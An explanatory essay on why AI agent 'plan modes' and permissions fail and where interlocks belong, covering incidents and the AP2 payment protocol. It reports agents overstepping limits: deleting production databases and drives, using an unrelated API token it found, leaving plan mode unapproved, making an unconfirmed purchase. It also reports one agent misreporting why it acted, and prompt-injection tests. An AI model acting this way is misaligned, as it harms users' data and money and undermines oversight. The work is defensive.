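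The staff suggested starting a new chat before planning, and wording requests as explicit updates to the plan. The user tried both, but the agent still edited the code. The staff then admitted that the workarounds didn't always help and said they had no date for a fix.

In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, Pineiro reported the same problem in March with a different model. Staff again called it a known issue and later told him that a recent update had fixed it. In *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*, Panos was advised to add a rule file, which gives the model more written instructions.

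According to Cursor's staff, plan mode restricted the agent more reliably at the start of a session than in long conversations. A lock on the editing tools would work equally well at any point, whereas a reminder in the context window can lose its effect as other text accumulates. Cursor's plan mode was therefore at least partly advisory. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* reached the same conclusion about a rival product in December 2025.

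The same confusion can arise when a mode's name suggests more than its maker promised. In *Codex edits files even "Chat" Mode*, a user complained that OpenAI's agent had changed files during an intended discussion. The documentation passage the user quoted recommended Chat for talking and planning but didn't mention blocking edits.

### The mode changed without the user

Around the start of December 2025, a Cursor user left his desk with an unfinished plan open in plan mode. When he came back, the agent had switched to agent mode, in which it can act, and had created about 50 files. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, he also reported that it had deleted and modified files, although the agent's own analysis describes only the new files in detail.

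The agent apparently started acting because of a message in its context window that began "Implement the plan as specified" and was labeled as a user request. None of the user's typed messages contained those words. They read like a template that the software inserts after someone approves a plan, so Cursor may have registered an approval that nobody gave.

In its analysis, the agent reached a similar conclusion, blaming the tool that creates plans for confirming them automatically. But it had first told the user that it switched modes because he "said implement the plan", and it dropped this explanation only after he objected. Its later theory may be right, but it had no access to Cursor's internal workings and was guessing from the conversation.

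Cursor's staff replied that the team already knew about plans running without confirmation and was working on the problem. They accepted that the user's absence ruled out an accidental click. A click just before he left could also have started the plan, but he denied making one. The same person probably filed this report and the one about the two test machines, since both spell the same swear word in the same unusual way, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence.

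In March 2026, an agent in plan mode suggested a heading for a section of the plan. The user replied "let's use it", meaning the heading, but the agent treated the reply as approval and carried out the whole plan. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing; user meant "update plan" not "execute"*, Baumgarten wrote that he was surprised to learn that edits were possible in plan mode at all.

Cursor has a setting that controls which mode changes it approves automatically. Staff told Baumgarten that the agent shouldn't leave plan mode by itself unless that setting allowed it. The agent left plan mode again, and he confirmed that the switch was automatic. Staff could not reproduce the problem but later told him that an update had addressed it.

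Stronger enforcement of plan mode would not have helped in either case if the software was treating plan mode as over. The flaw was in the transition out of plan mode. In Baumgarten's case, a model's reading of "let's use it" was enough to arm the agent.

### The agent used authority that nobody meant to give it

An agent can also exceed its limits by using permissions that belong to a person or to another program. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour outage while engineers were using the company's coding agent, Kiro. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, working autonomously, had run into a problem and chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

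Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. The engineers therefore seem to have misjudged what the agent could do, though none of them has publicly said what they believed.

Amazon disputes the story. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. The company also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false.

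The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the employees also mentioned the faulty permissions. Amazon and the employees disagree about which of these to call the cause. After the outage, Amazon required peer review for access to production, which makes sense on either account.

Amazon has a commercial reason to play down its product's role, and the employees are anonymous. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) gives another reason for caution about Amazon's account. According to CNBC, an internal document for a March 2026 meeting about other outages first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

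The PocketOS case is much better documented, because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday, 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor's agent working in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's system. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

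The agent had no credential for this, so it looked for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the request erased the production database and its backups in nine seconds. He had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data.

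The next day, rental customers arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. At the time, his latest usable backup was three months old.

Many retellings leave out that the data was recovered. Railway keeps disaster backups separate from its main systems, and it restored the database on the Sunday, so the lasting harm was a weekend of disruption. Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

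Crane and Railway agree on the main events, including the token and the deletion request, but disagree about whether the token had to be so powerful. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Limiting the token to one project might not have prevented the deletion, however, because a token for managing a live site's domains presumably has to reach the live site. Crane needed a token that could change domains there without being able to delete anything.

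Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent used the API instead, where deletion was immediate. A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API.

Crane's title refers to a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. This is a reasonable description of the mistake, but the agent wrote it after Crane asked for an explanation, and it isn't a record of what happened inside the model. The safety rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive Git commands. Deleting a storage volume with a web request isn't one, so following the rule exactly would not have protected the database.

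Crane later told Leib, "I thought we were protected." He had reason to think so, because the agent was working in staging and its written rules prohibited destructive commands. But the token determined what the agent could reach, regardless of which environment its task was in.

The AI company Anthropic has recorded similar incidents in an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models taking initiative the user hadn't intended. It published the examples while introducing a product meant to catch such actions, but it had little reason to invent embarrassing stories about its own models.

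### The agent acted on the wrong database

In late July 2026, a developer trying out Claude Code for the first time gave it access to a personal project's live database and had it repair the database's structure. All 22 tables were gone within about ten minutes. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*.

The command responsible, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds harmless because it compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma is a tool that keeps this structure in step with a program's code. To make the comparison, it may need a "shadow database", a disposable copy in which it replays earlier changes. Prisma wipes this copy at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database.

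The main source for the incident entry is the developer's own Reddit post. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) supports the mechanism and appears to refer to the same case. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting a new version that has no shadow database. But he also admits, against his employer's interest, that one address in the wrong field could make the older version silently erase a real database.

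Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked AI agents from running its most destructive commands until a person consents. This safeguard didn't save the developer's tables. The project may have used an older version, or the safeguard may not have covered a command whose stated purpose is to compare.

People can make the same mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi described running the same command with the live database's address in the same field and losing every table. An approval prompt might not have helped either user, since it would have shown a command called "diff" followed by a long address.

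Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent deleted the production system, including a database with years of course material. A setup mistake on his new laptop had left the automation unable to tell real resources from duplicates. He got the data back with help from Amazon's support staff. Grigorev publicly accepted much of the blame, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes, according to Nolan.

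Both developers knew that the agent could change things, but not which system the next command would change.

### The user had turned off the prompts

In November 2025, a photographer in Greece who gave his name as Tassos M was using Google's coding tool Antigravity to build a program to sort his photos by rating. He had Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. While trying to clear the project's cache, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. The command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and in this case it targeted his entire D: drive.

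The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and he couldn't recover the files, but he had copies of most of them on another drive. He told The Register about the deletion (*Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025) and published a video with details of the agent's activity. Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating, without confirming or denying his account.

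Tassos asked the agent afterwards whether he had ever given it permission to delete everything on the drive, and it replied that he "absolutely did not". That may have matched what he intended, but in practice his settings had given it permission, because Turbo mode lets the agent run commands without asking and apparently nothing confined those commands to the project's folder.

He accepted part of the blame and assigned the rest to Google for building a tool with no protection against obviously dangerous commands. That seems fair, since he isn't a professional developer and Google advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professionals. A person can understand that "Turbo" means fewer interruptions without realising that a cache-clearing job could reach every file on the drive. In July 2026, another user reported in *CRITICAL BUG* that Antigravity had wiped the C: drive of a Windows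 laptop.

### Which of these failures would an enforced mode have stopped?

An enforced disarmed mode would have stopped the failures in which the user wanted the agent only to look or propose changes. It would have helped much less where the user had asked the agent to make changes, because the agent would have been armed anyway.

| Case | Would an enforced disarmed mode have stopped it? | Why |
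|---|---|---|
| Replit, code freeze | Yes | The agent could not have written to the live database, whatever it made of the instruction. |
| OpenClaw, Yue's inbox | Yes | With read-only access to the mail, the agent could have lost her instruction without deleting anything. |
| Cursor, edits in plan mode | Yes | The harness would have blocked the edits, even in a long conversation. |
| Cursor, two test machines | Partly | It would have stopped the agent from killing processes if plan mode was on, as the user reports. The deletion may have happened before that. |
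| Cursor, user away from his desk | Only with a protected transition | The software apparently treated the plan as approved, which would have lifted the block. |
| Cursor, "let's use it" | Only with a protected transition | The agent could not have started if approval had required a button and not a phrase. |
| Amazon, Kiro | Probably not | The engineers were using Kiro to make changes. They needed limits on what it could change, and a sign-off that its operator's permissions could not override. |
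| PocketOS | Only if the mode also covered the token | The agent was there to work on staging. Blocking edits to local files would not have stopped a web request with a powerful token. |
| Live database used as shadow database | No | The developer had armed the agent for production, and the command looked like a comparison. |
| Grigorev's website | No | He had let the agent carry out the changes, and it mistook the real system for duplicates. |
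| Antigravity, Turbo mode | No | The user had chosen a mode that runs commands without asking. A limit to the project's folder would have saved the drive. |

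## Where must an interlock sit to hold when the model errs?

Suppose an agent is looking for unused tables in a shop's live database. It is disarmed, so it should only list them. But the model mistakes the `orders_2019` table, which the accountants still need, for a leftover copy and requests its deletion.

An interlock can block that request in six places: the instructions to the model, the list of tools the model sees, a gate in the harness, the operating system's sandbox, the credential, and the database service itself. Checks closer to the data depend less on the model being right, but they have less information about what the user wanted.

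### The instructions to the model

An instruction such as "never delete a table that is in use" doesn't help here, because the model believes that nobody uses this one. "Never delete anything" is better, but the model still has to apply it. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, after 30 or more tool calls agents routinely break instructions that they followed reliably in the first few turns. OpenDev's developers found that short reminders just before a decision worked better, although a reminder on every turn became noise. They give no figures for this.

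Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of written procedures in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*. Their agents served simulated bank customers and had to verify a customer's identity before changing anything. The procedures cut the share of tasks in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unauthorised change from 41.7% to 15.6%, but the share it completed correctly also fell, from 25% to about 16%. Models that seldom broke the rule without the procedures didn't improve.

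In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents given only guidelines did worse than agents given none in several categories of misbehaviour. The paper attributes this to guidelines that called for precise edits when the tools allowed only coarse ones. Combining the guidelines with narrower tools, such as one that can only change the body of a named function, addressed both problems.

Written rules can reduce the number of bad requests, but they guarantee nothing about any particular one.

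### The list of tools

The harness sends the model a list of available tools with every call. If the list has no delete tool, the model has no ordinary way to request a deletion. OpenDev's developers recommend making unsafe tools "invisible, not blocked", because a model that sees a dangerous tool can argue for an exception or keep trying variations. They drew this lesson from building one product and didn't test it against blocking.

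The harness also has to reject calls to tools that aren't on the list, since models sometimes invent tools. One small model in the bank experiment, LFM-2.5, made 20 calls to tools that didn't exist.

A short list of tools can still include one that does more than its name suggests. An agent with a general tool for shell commands can delete the table without a delete tool. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) describes a planning mode for the coding agent Pi that rejects both the tool for writing files and a shell command that would create a file.

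Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, change the list at every step. Each tool has a risk level, a set *R* of facts it needs in order to work, and a set *α* of authorisation variables, such as `deletion_approved` or `payment_confirmed`. If *s* is the set of facts established so far, a risky tool can appear only when

*R* ⊆ *s* and *α* ⊆ *s*

The tool must also be the next step on the best route to the goal. The best route is the one with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus *λ* times the total risk. A medium-risk tool adds 1 to the total risk and a high-risk tool adds 4. Only trusted steps, such as user confirmation, may set an authorisation variable. If one is missing and no trusted step can set it, the tool stays hidden and the system asks for outside help.

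In one test, emails and files contained planted instructions for the agent to send, share or delete something, an attack called prompt injection. With a filter based only on whether a tool was useful, each of seven models made the forbidden call in 25% of 240 trials. With the authorisation check, none of them did. When the planted text could set the authorisation variable, the rate returned to 25%.

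The identical results for seven models are less impressive than they look. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks themselves, and the 25% comes from the 20 of 80 tasks in which the usefulness filter exposed the dangerous tool too early. The benchmark also treats reading a file as establishing `deletion_approved`, which ensures that the agent has looked at the file but not that a person has agreed to delete it.

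The check can also block legitimate work. With *λ* set to 0.5, half of the tasks that needed a risky action failed because the tool never appeared. With *λ* at 2, none failed for that reason, and the models used about 17% more tokens than with the usefulness filter.

Hiding tools works badly when the harness has to infer when to hide them. Lim and colleagues built a state machine that offered different tools in each phase of a conversation, but its code sometimes misidentified the phase. When they added the state machine to DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the success rate fell from 46% to 20%, and the share of tasks with unauthorised changes went from 4.3% to 4.4%. The state machine also changed the model's instructions, so the hidden tools may not explain the whole drop in success.

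OpenDev's planner avoids the guess because its list never includes tools for changing the project. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) suggest in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* that the agent write a complete plan first and then receive only the tools for the current step. An agent adding up costs then can't send an email. But if the plan wrongly includes deleting `orders_2019`, the agent will have the delete tool at that step, so they also recommend human approval before irreversible actions.

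### A gate in the harness

A gate checks each tool call after the model makes it and before the harness runs it. Lim and colleagues replaced their state machine with a gate that had one rule. If the agent tried to change data before verifying the customer's identity, the harness intercepted the call and sent the agent an instruction to verify first.

With the gate, none of the 467 data-changing calls ran before verification. The gate guarantees this if its code is correct, so the more useful finding is that the success rate was 49%, about the same as without it. The cost per task rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 cents, partly because some conversations became longer. The test covered only one model.

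The gate ensured that verification came first, but not that the change was right. An agent can verify a customer and still close the wrong account. Without a gate, about 28% of the same model's data-changing calls had details that differed from the expected ones.

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a more general gate with four variables, none of which the model sets.

| Variable | What it determines | Who sets it | Values for a deletion |
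|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which tools the agent may use | The operator's policy | The delete tool is on the list or it isn't |
| Intent | How serious an action this task may involve | Whoever or whatever started the task | 0 for a routine scheduled job, 1 for a person's ordinary request, 2 for an explicit override |
| Impact | How serious this call is | The tool's author | 2 (reading is 0 and writing is 1) |
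| Clearance | Whether this user may do this to this resource | An outside service | Allow or deny |

A call runs only if the tool is in scope, the call's impact exceeds neither the intent nor the tool's separate cap, and the outside service allows it. Under an ordinary request, deleting `orders_2019` fails because its impact of 2 exceeds the intent of 1.

These levels are coarse. In one of the paper's examples, a user with intent 1 asks the agent to delete a temporary file, and the gate blocks the deletion. If users have to choose the override for every small deletion, they will probably start choosing it by habit.

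KAIJU doesn't tell the model why a call failed, so that the model can't learn where the limits are and work around them. But when a call fails, KAIJU automatically looks for another way to do the same thing, and a blocked deletion looks like any other failure. The gate checks each alternative too, so this is mainly a problem if the gate misjudges one of them. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) instead has the harness tell the model that the call was refused and that it shouldn't retry by other means. This tells the model more about the limits and relies on its cooperation, but it makes sense for an agent that has made an honest mistake.

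Guerin and Guerin report that the gate's overhead is less than a millisecond, and they title their conclusion "Safety at no cost". Their experiments measured speed, accuracy and task completion, but not how many harmful calls the gate stopped or how many useful ones it refused, so how much useful work the gate prevents is unknown.

Agentao has four modes: read-only, workspace-write, full-access and plan. Its published decision procedure first refuses actions that are never allowed. In read-only mode, it then refuses any tool not labelled as read-only. Next, it applies any prohibitions for that run, followed by the rules set by the host (the application that contains the agent) and then those of the current mode. If no rule applies, the tool's own label determines whether to ask the user or go ahead.

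The order matters because the first matching rule applies. Plan mode is supposed to prevent file writes, but its rules come after the host's, so in the procedure as published, a host rule that allows file writes would also apply in plan mode. Read-only mode doesn't have this problem because its check comes earlier. Agentao refuses unknown tools and malformed calls, but if no rule covers a known tool and the tool's author forgot to require confirmation, the tool runs without it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how accurately the system enforces permissions.

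A gate can also check facts that the model may have got wrong. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) blocks edits to a file that the agent hasn't read during the session, and detects whether something else has modified the file since then. A similar gate for databases could check when someone last used `orders_2019`, which would catch this mistake.

### Why shell commands are hard to judge

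A gate can easily recognise a call to a tool named `delete_table`. A shell command is harder to classify because the same program can do both harmless and destructive things. *Stop asking me* (2026), a post about Claude Code's permissions, notes that `gcloud`, Google's program for managing cloud services, can both read logs and change infrastructure, and that a Python script may do a calculation or call an outside service. The command that runs the script often doesn't show which, because the script's instructions are in another file.

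The database has the same problem. `psql` can list the tables in a PostgreSQL database or delete them. A rule that looks for the word "drop", part of the deletion command, would catch the request to delete `orders_2019`. It would also block a harmless search for that word in the documentation and miss a test script that clears the database before each run.

One line can also contain several commands. CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules* says the coding agent splits such a line and checks each part. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, while an allow rule applies only if every part matches.

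OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff let Codex use some programs only in particular ways. With `kubectl`, which manages groups of servers, Codex may run the `get`, `describe` and `logs` commands outside the sandbox without approval. This works because `kubectl` has separate commands for reading and changing things. A list of allowed commands will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it is safer for a disarmed agent than a list of forbidden ones, which will sometimes miss a harmful command.

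KAIJU also judges the impact of shell commands by matching patterns, so its comparison of numbers is only as reliable as those patterns. A company can avoid the problem by removing the shell tool, which an agent that only looks after a database may not need. But *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) calls the shell indispensable for realistic coding work, since the agent uses it to run tests and build software. Zup's team instead made it possible to block the whole tool, block particular commands, or require approval for every use.

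### The operating-system sandbox

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so the sandbox doesn't need to interpret commands. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, these limits also apply to any scripts and programs the command starts. A University of Vermont guide contrasts sandboxing with Claude Code's permission rules, which Claude Code itself enforces before a tool runs.

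The sandbox protects files outside the agent's working folder, but the shop's `orders_2019` data is on a remote server, so only the network limits can help. OpenAI's staff run Codex with a list of permitted and forbidden destinations, and unfamiliar ones need approval. If the agent has to read from the database, the database's address must be on the permitted list, which also lets deletion requests through because they go to the same address.

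Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic notes that file tools and MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to outside services) run outside it. A database tool connected through an MCP server could therefore delete a table even when the sandbox is working correctly. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine would confine these tools too, but this takes more setup.

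Users can also be wrong about whether the sandbox is on. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands outside the sandbox. A setting makes Claude Code refuse instead. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking for a new file in a folder that should be off limits and checking whether the file appears.

### The credential

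The database enforces each account's permissions. If the agent's account can only read, the database rejects any request to delete `orders_2019`, whether it comes from a delete tool, a shell command or a script. The table remains protected even if the instructions, the gate and the sandbox all fail. The restricted account is an independent barrier, like the hardware interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked.

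This protection works only if the agent can't get a stronger credential. At PocketOS, the agent found one in an unrelated file. The harness should therefore keep the credential for armed mode where the agent's commands can't read it. OpenAI's staff store Codex's login credentials in the operating system's secure storage and tie Codex's use to the company's workspace. This protects the credentials and helps trace activity, but it doesn't reduce what the credentials permit.

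Database permissions also don't always match the harm someone wants to prevent. An account that can delete rows but not tables can still empty `orders_2019`. In PostgreSQL, the account that creates a table owns it and can delete it, so an agent that builds tables for its own analysis needs a separate area for them.

The extra work is mostly administrative. Someone has to create at least two accounts, keep their permissions up to date, and make sure the harness switches between them correctly. For a database with important records, the work seems well worth doing.

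Once the agent is armed, its credential limits it only coarsely. Standard table permissions let an account delete from a table, but they can't restrict it to "these 4,072 records in the next twenty minutes". The gate has to enforce those limits, while the credential prevents the agent from going beyond that table if the gate fails.

### The remote service

The database service can apply its own rules to requests from valid accounts. For example, many cloud providers let customers protect a database against deletion until someone turns the protection off. This protection usually covers the whole database, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a single table.

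A rule in the service applies to every agent, script and employee. KAIJU's clearance check can use the same facts about a resource, but only the harness calls it, so it doesn't cover a request that reaches the database some other way.

The service has no record of what the user and the agent discussed, so a valid account's request to delete `orders_2019` looks the same whether the accountants have agreed or the model has made a mistake. Jin and colleagues likewise caution that their harness can't guarantee how an outside service will behave after the harness has authorised a request. The service can still delay the deletion, which gives people time to notice a mistake.

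For the disarmed agent in this example, the read-only credential is the best main interlock. A gate and a short tool list are still useful because they stop most bad requests earlier and can return a reason for the refusal.

### Rules for arming

When the shop wants to delete tables, someone has to arm the agent. Six rules keep an armed agent within its limits, but each also hinders some legitimate work.

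**Only a person can arm the agent.** Otherwise the mistaken belief that leads the model to request a deletion could also lead it to arm itself. This can happen indirectly. In one of Agentao's example policies, the harness sends a reply to a customer if the model reports a confidence of at least 0.9 in the call, so an overconfident model can authorise its own message.

The drawback is that a person may not be available at 3 a.m. In Agentao's example of a scheduled nightly report, no one is there to answer approval prompts, so the host decides beforehand which tools the agent may use. A person could likewise arm the agent in the evening for one specified deletion that night. This is less safe than having someone there, because circumstances may change before the deletion runs.

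Disarming shouldn't depend on the model either. In KAIJU, an operator's message holds back all pending steps, but steps already running finish. A model then decides whether to continue, stop or make a new plan, so the message can't serve as an emergency stop.

**The grant names its target.** A grant to delete `orders_2019` from a database with a specific identifier doesn't let the agent delete `orders_2020`, or a table called `orders_2019` in another database. This doesn't help if the person approving the grant shares the agent's mistaken belief that `orders_2019` is a leftover copy. Naming the target is also awkward when it doesn't exist yet, as with temporary tables that the agent will create overnight and then need to delete. Keeping temporary tables in a separate area that contains nothing else would allow a broader grant for that area.

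**The armed state expires.** Expiry protects against a grant that everyone has forgotten. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an approval for file edits ends with the session, but if a user chooses not to be asked again about a shell command, the approval is permanent for that command in that project.

OpenDev's developers argue for saving "always allow" rules permanently, because people who have to approve the same operations in every session get tired and start approving everything. That supports a permanent rule for running tests, but people should rarely need to delete tables, so approving each deletion is unlikely to tire them.

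A time limit can also interrupt a job halfway. If deleting a set of related tables takes 25 minutes and the grant lasts 20, some tables may disappear while others still refer to them. Many databases can prevent this by grouping the changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Where that isn't possible, the harness should estimate the job's duration before starting it and allow some margin.

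**A restart leaves the agent disarmed.** As with a robot cell, a person should check the situation before work resumes. But this means an overnight job that crashes at 1 a.m. waits until morning for that check. Saving a record of completed steps makes the check shorter, and the agent can resume reading immediately because reading doesn't require it to be armed.

**A sub-agent may take only actions that its parent may take.** An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a job. Agentao checks permissions on each tool call a sub-agent makes and records which agent started the sub-agent.

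A parent agent and its sub-agents must also share limits on totals. If a parent may delete 100 records and starts ten sub-agents with the same limit, the sub-agents could delete 1,000 between them. A single counter in the harness prevents this. Disarming the parent must also disarm its sub-agents, or one of them may carry on deleting.

Under this rule, even a coordinating agent that only hands out work must have permission to delete if any of its sub-agents needs it. It would be safer for the person to arm the deleting sub-agent directly and leave the coordinator disarmed, but that would break the rule and require the person to understand how the agents divide the work.

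In KAIJU, the gate refuses a call if the clearance service is unreachable or takes too long. Otherwise, a network fault could disable the interlock without anyone noticing. But this rule also means that a fault in the approval service stops every action that needs approval, and a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

For deleting old tables, a 43-minute delay hardly matters. With an agent that heats a greenhouse, the backup thermostat would have to take over.

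### What undo can and can't replace

People need fewer checks beforehand if they can easily reverse a mistake. OpenDev records a file's contents before each change the agent makes with its file tools, and one command restores the earlier version. This log doesn't cover changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also takes a snapshot of the project's files at every step that modifies them.

These snapshots leave out files that the project's version-control settings ignore. That is sensible for files the software can rebuild, but developers often also ignore local settings and local databases, which may be impossible to rebuild. The snapshots also contain nothing from a remote server, so they can't bring back `orders_2019`.

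A database needs its own backups or a delay before deletion becomes permanent, such as Railway's 48-hour delay. Two days is too short for accountants who open a table only at the end of the year. A longer delay lets people catch more mistakes, but it uses more storage and can conflict with a duty to erase personal data promptly.

The agent's credential must not be able to delete the backups or shorten the delay. Otherwise a single mistake could remove both the table and the means of restoring it. Someone also has to test restoring the backups, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

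Restoring the table doesn't undo everything that happened while it was missing. If the shop's website needs the table, customers can't place orders until it is back.

A delay on payments works only if it comes before the money leaves. A shop can hold an agent's payments for an hour so that an employee can cancel them, but this doesn't suit purchases that have to go through immediately, such as a ticket that may sell out.

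Nobody can undo an injury from a robot's movement, so there the interlock has to work beforehand.

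## How can an agent be authorised to spend money?

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged in to grocery delivery services for it without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the minimum order was $20, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

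The order came to $31.43, according to Fowler's column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. The column lists $13.19 for the eggs, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag. Operator reported spending $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

OpenAI had meant Operator to ask the user before any purchase. The company admitted that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was probably not the only case. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask, which suggests that the safeguard depended at least partly on the model's judgement.

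When Fowler logged in, he in effect armed Operator to buy anything his card would cover for the whole session. A user can instead arm an agent for one purchase at a time, so that it has no means of paying while it is only comparing prices.

### Mandates

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for authorising agents to spend money and published it in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that promotes passkeys as a replacement for passwords.

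A mandate in AP2 is a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. Version 0.2 has two types:

- The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and goes to the merchant.
- The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. It goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet.

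Either type can be closed, meaning it authorises one specific purchase, or open, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

Older descriptions use other terms. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025), PayPal's announcement of its support for the protocol, describes a "cart mandate" for a finished cart and an "intent mandate" for conditions the user approves in advance. Closed checkout mandates have since replaced cart mandates, and open mandates have replaced intent mandates. The term "payment mandate" is still in use, but it originally meant a short record that showed banks and card networks an agent was involved.

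### When the user is present

Suppose a user wants to buy sneakers and is there to approve the order. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The agent fills a cart. The merchant returns a signed checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface, a screen that shows them to the user.
3. The user approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
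4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant checks the mandate against the current cart and asks its payment processor to take the money.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the merchant then return signed receipts.

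Both closed mandates contain the same hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's signed checkout. If someone changes the price or swaps an item after the user approves the purchase, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must refuse the order. For the same reason, a thief can't use a stolen payment mandate to pay for a different cart.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the trusted surface must not use a language model, and every check must run in deterministic code. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* explains why: the protocol is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so every agent is treated as a potential attacker. The agent can request the user's signature but can't produce it, which satisfies the rule that only a person can arm an agent.

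The trusted surface can be a wallet, a browser, a bank's app or a part of the shopping app that doesn't use a model. If it's part of the shopping app, the company that provides the agent can hold the signing key but has to keep it out of the agent's reach. The merchant then has to trust that the company asked the user for approval. If the software registered an approval that nobody gave, as Cursor's apparently did, the signature would still be valid.

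### When the user signs limits in advance

A user who won't be there for the purchase signs open mandates instead. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates specify that key, so no other agent can use them. The merchant and the credential provider receive both the user's limits and the agent's purchase, and check that the purchase is within the limits. They must refuse the purchase if they don't recognise a limit, and they can ask the user to approve it directly.

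In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user authorises an agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers, in women's size 9, from one merchant, for at most $200, within one hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment of $199. The table shows how the same limits would apply to some other attempted purchases.

| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
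| The sneakers for $199 | Allowed | Merchant and credential provider |
| The sneakers for $195 plus $10 shipping | Refused: the total is over $200 | Credential provider |
| A different pair for $150 from the same merchant | Refused: the item isn't on the list | Merchant |
| The same sneakers for $180 from another shop | Refused: the shop isn't on the list | Merchant and credential provider |
| The sneakers for $199 after 61 minutes | Refused: the mandates have expired | Merchant and credential provider |

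The cap applies to the whole payment, including fees, which matters for orders like Fowler's, where the fees and tip more than doubled the price of the eggs. Having two companies check the limits also helps if one is careless or dishonest. A shop that isn't on the list might ignore the checkout mandate, but the credential provider should still refuse to issue a token.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a user can also let the agent reuse an open mandate, for example once a month and at most 12 times, with a budget for the total. The credential provider then has to keep a running count.

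### Weak points in the limits

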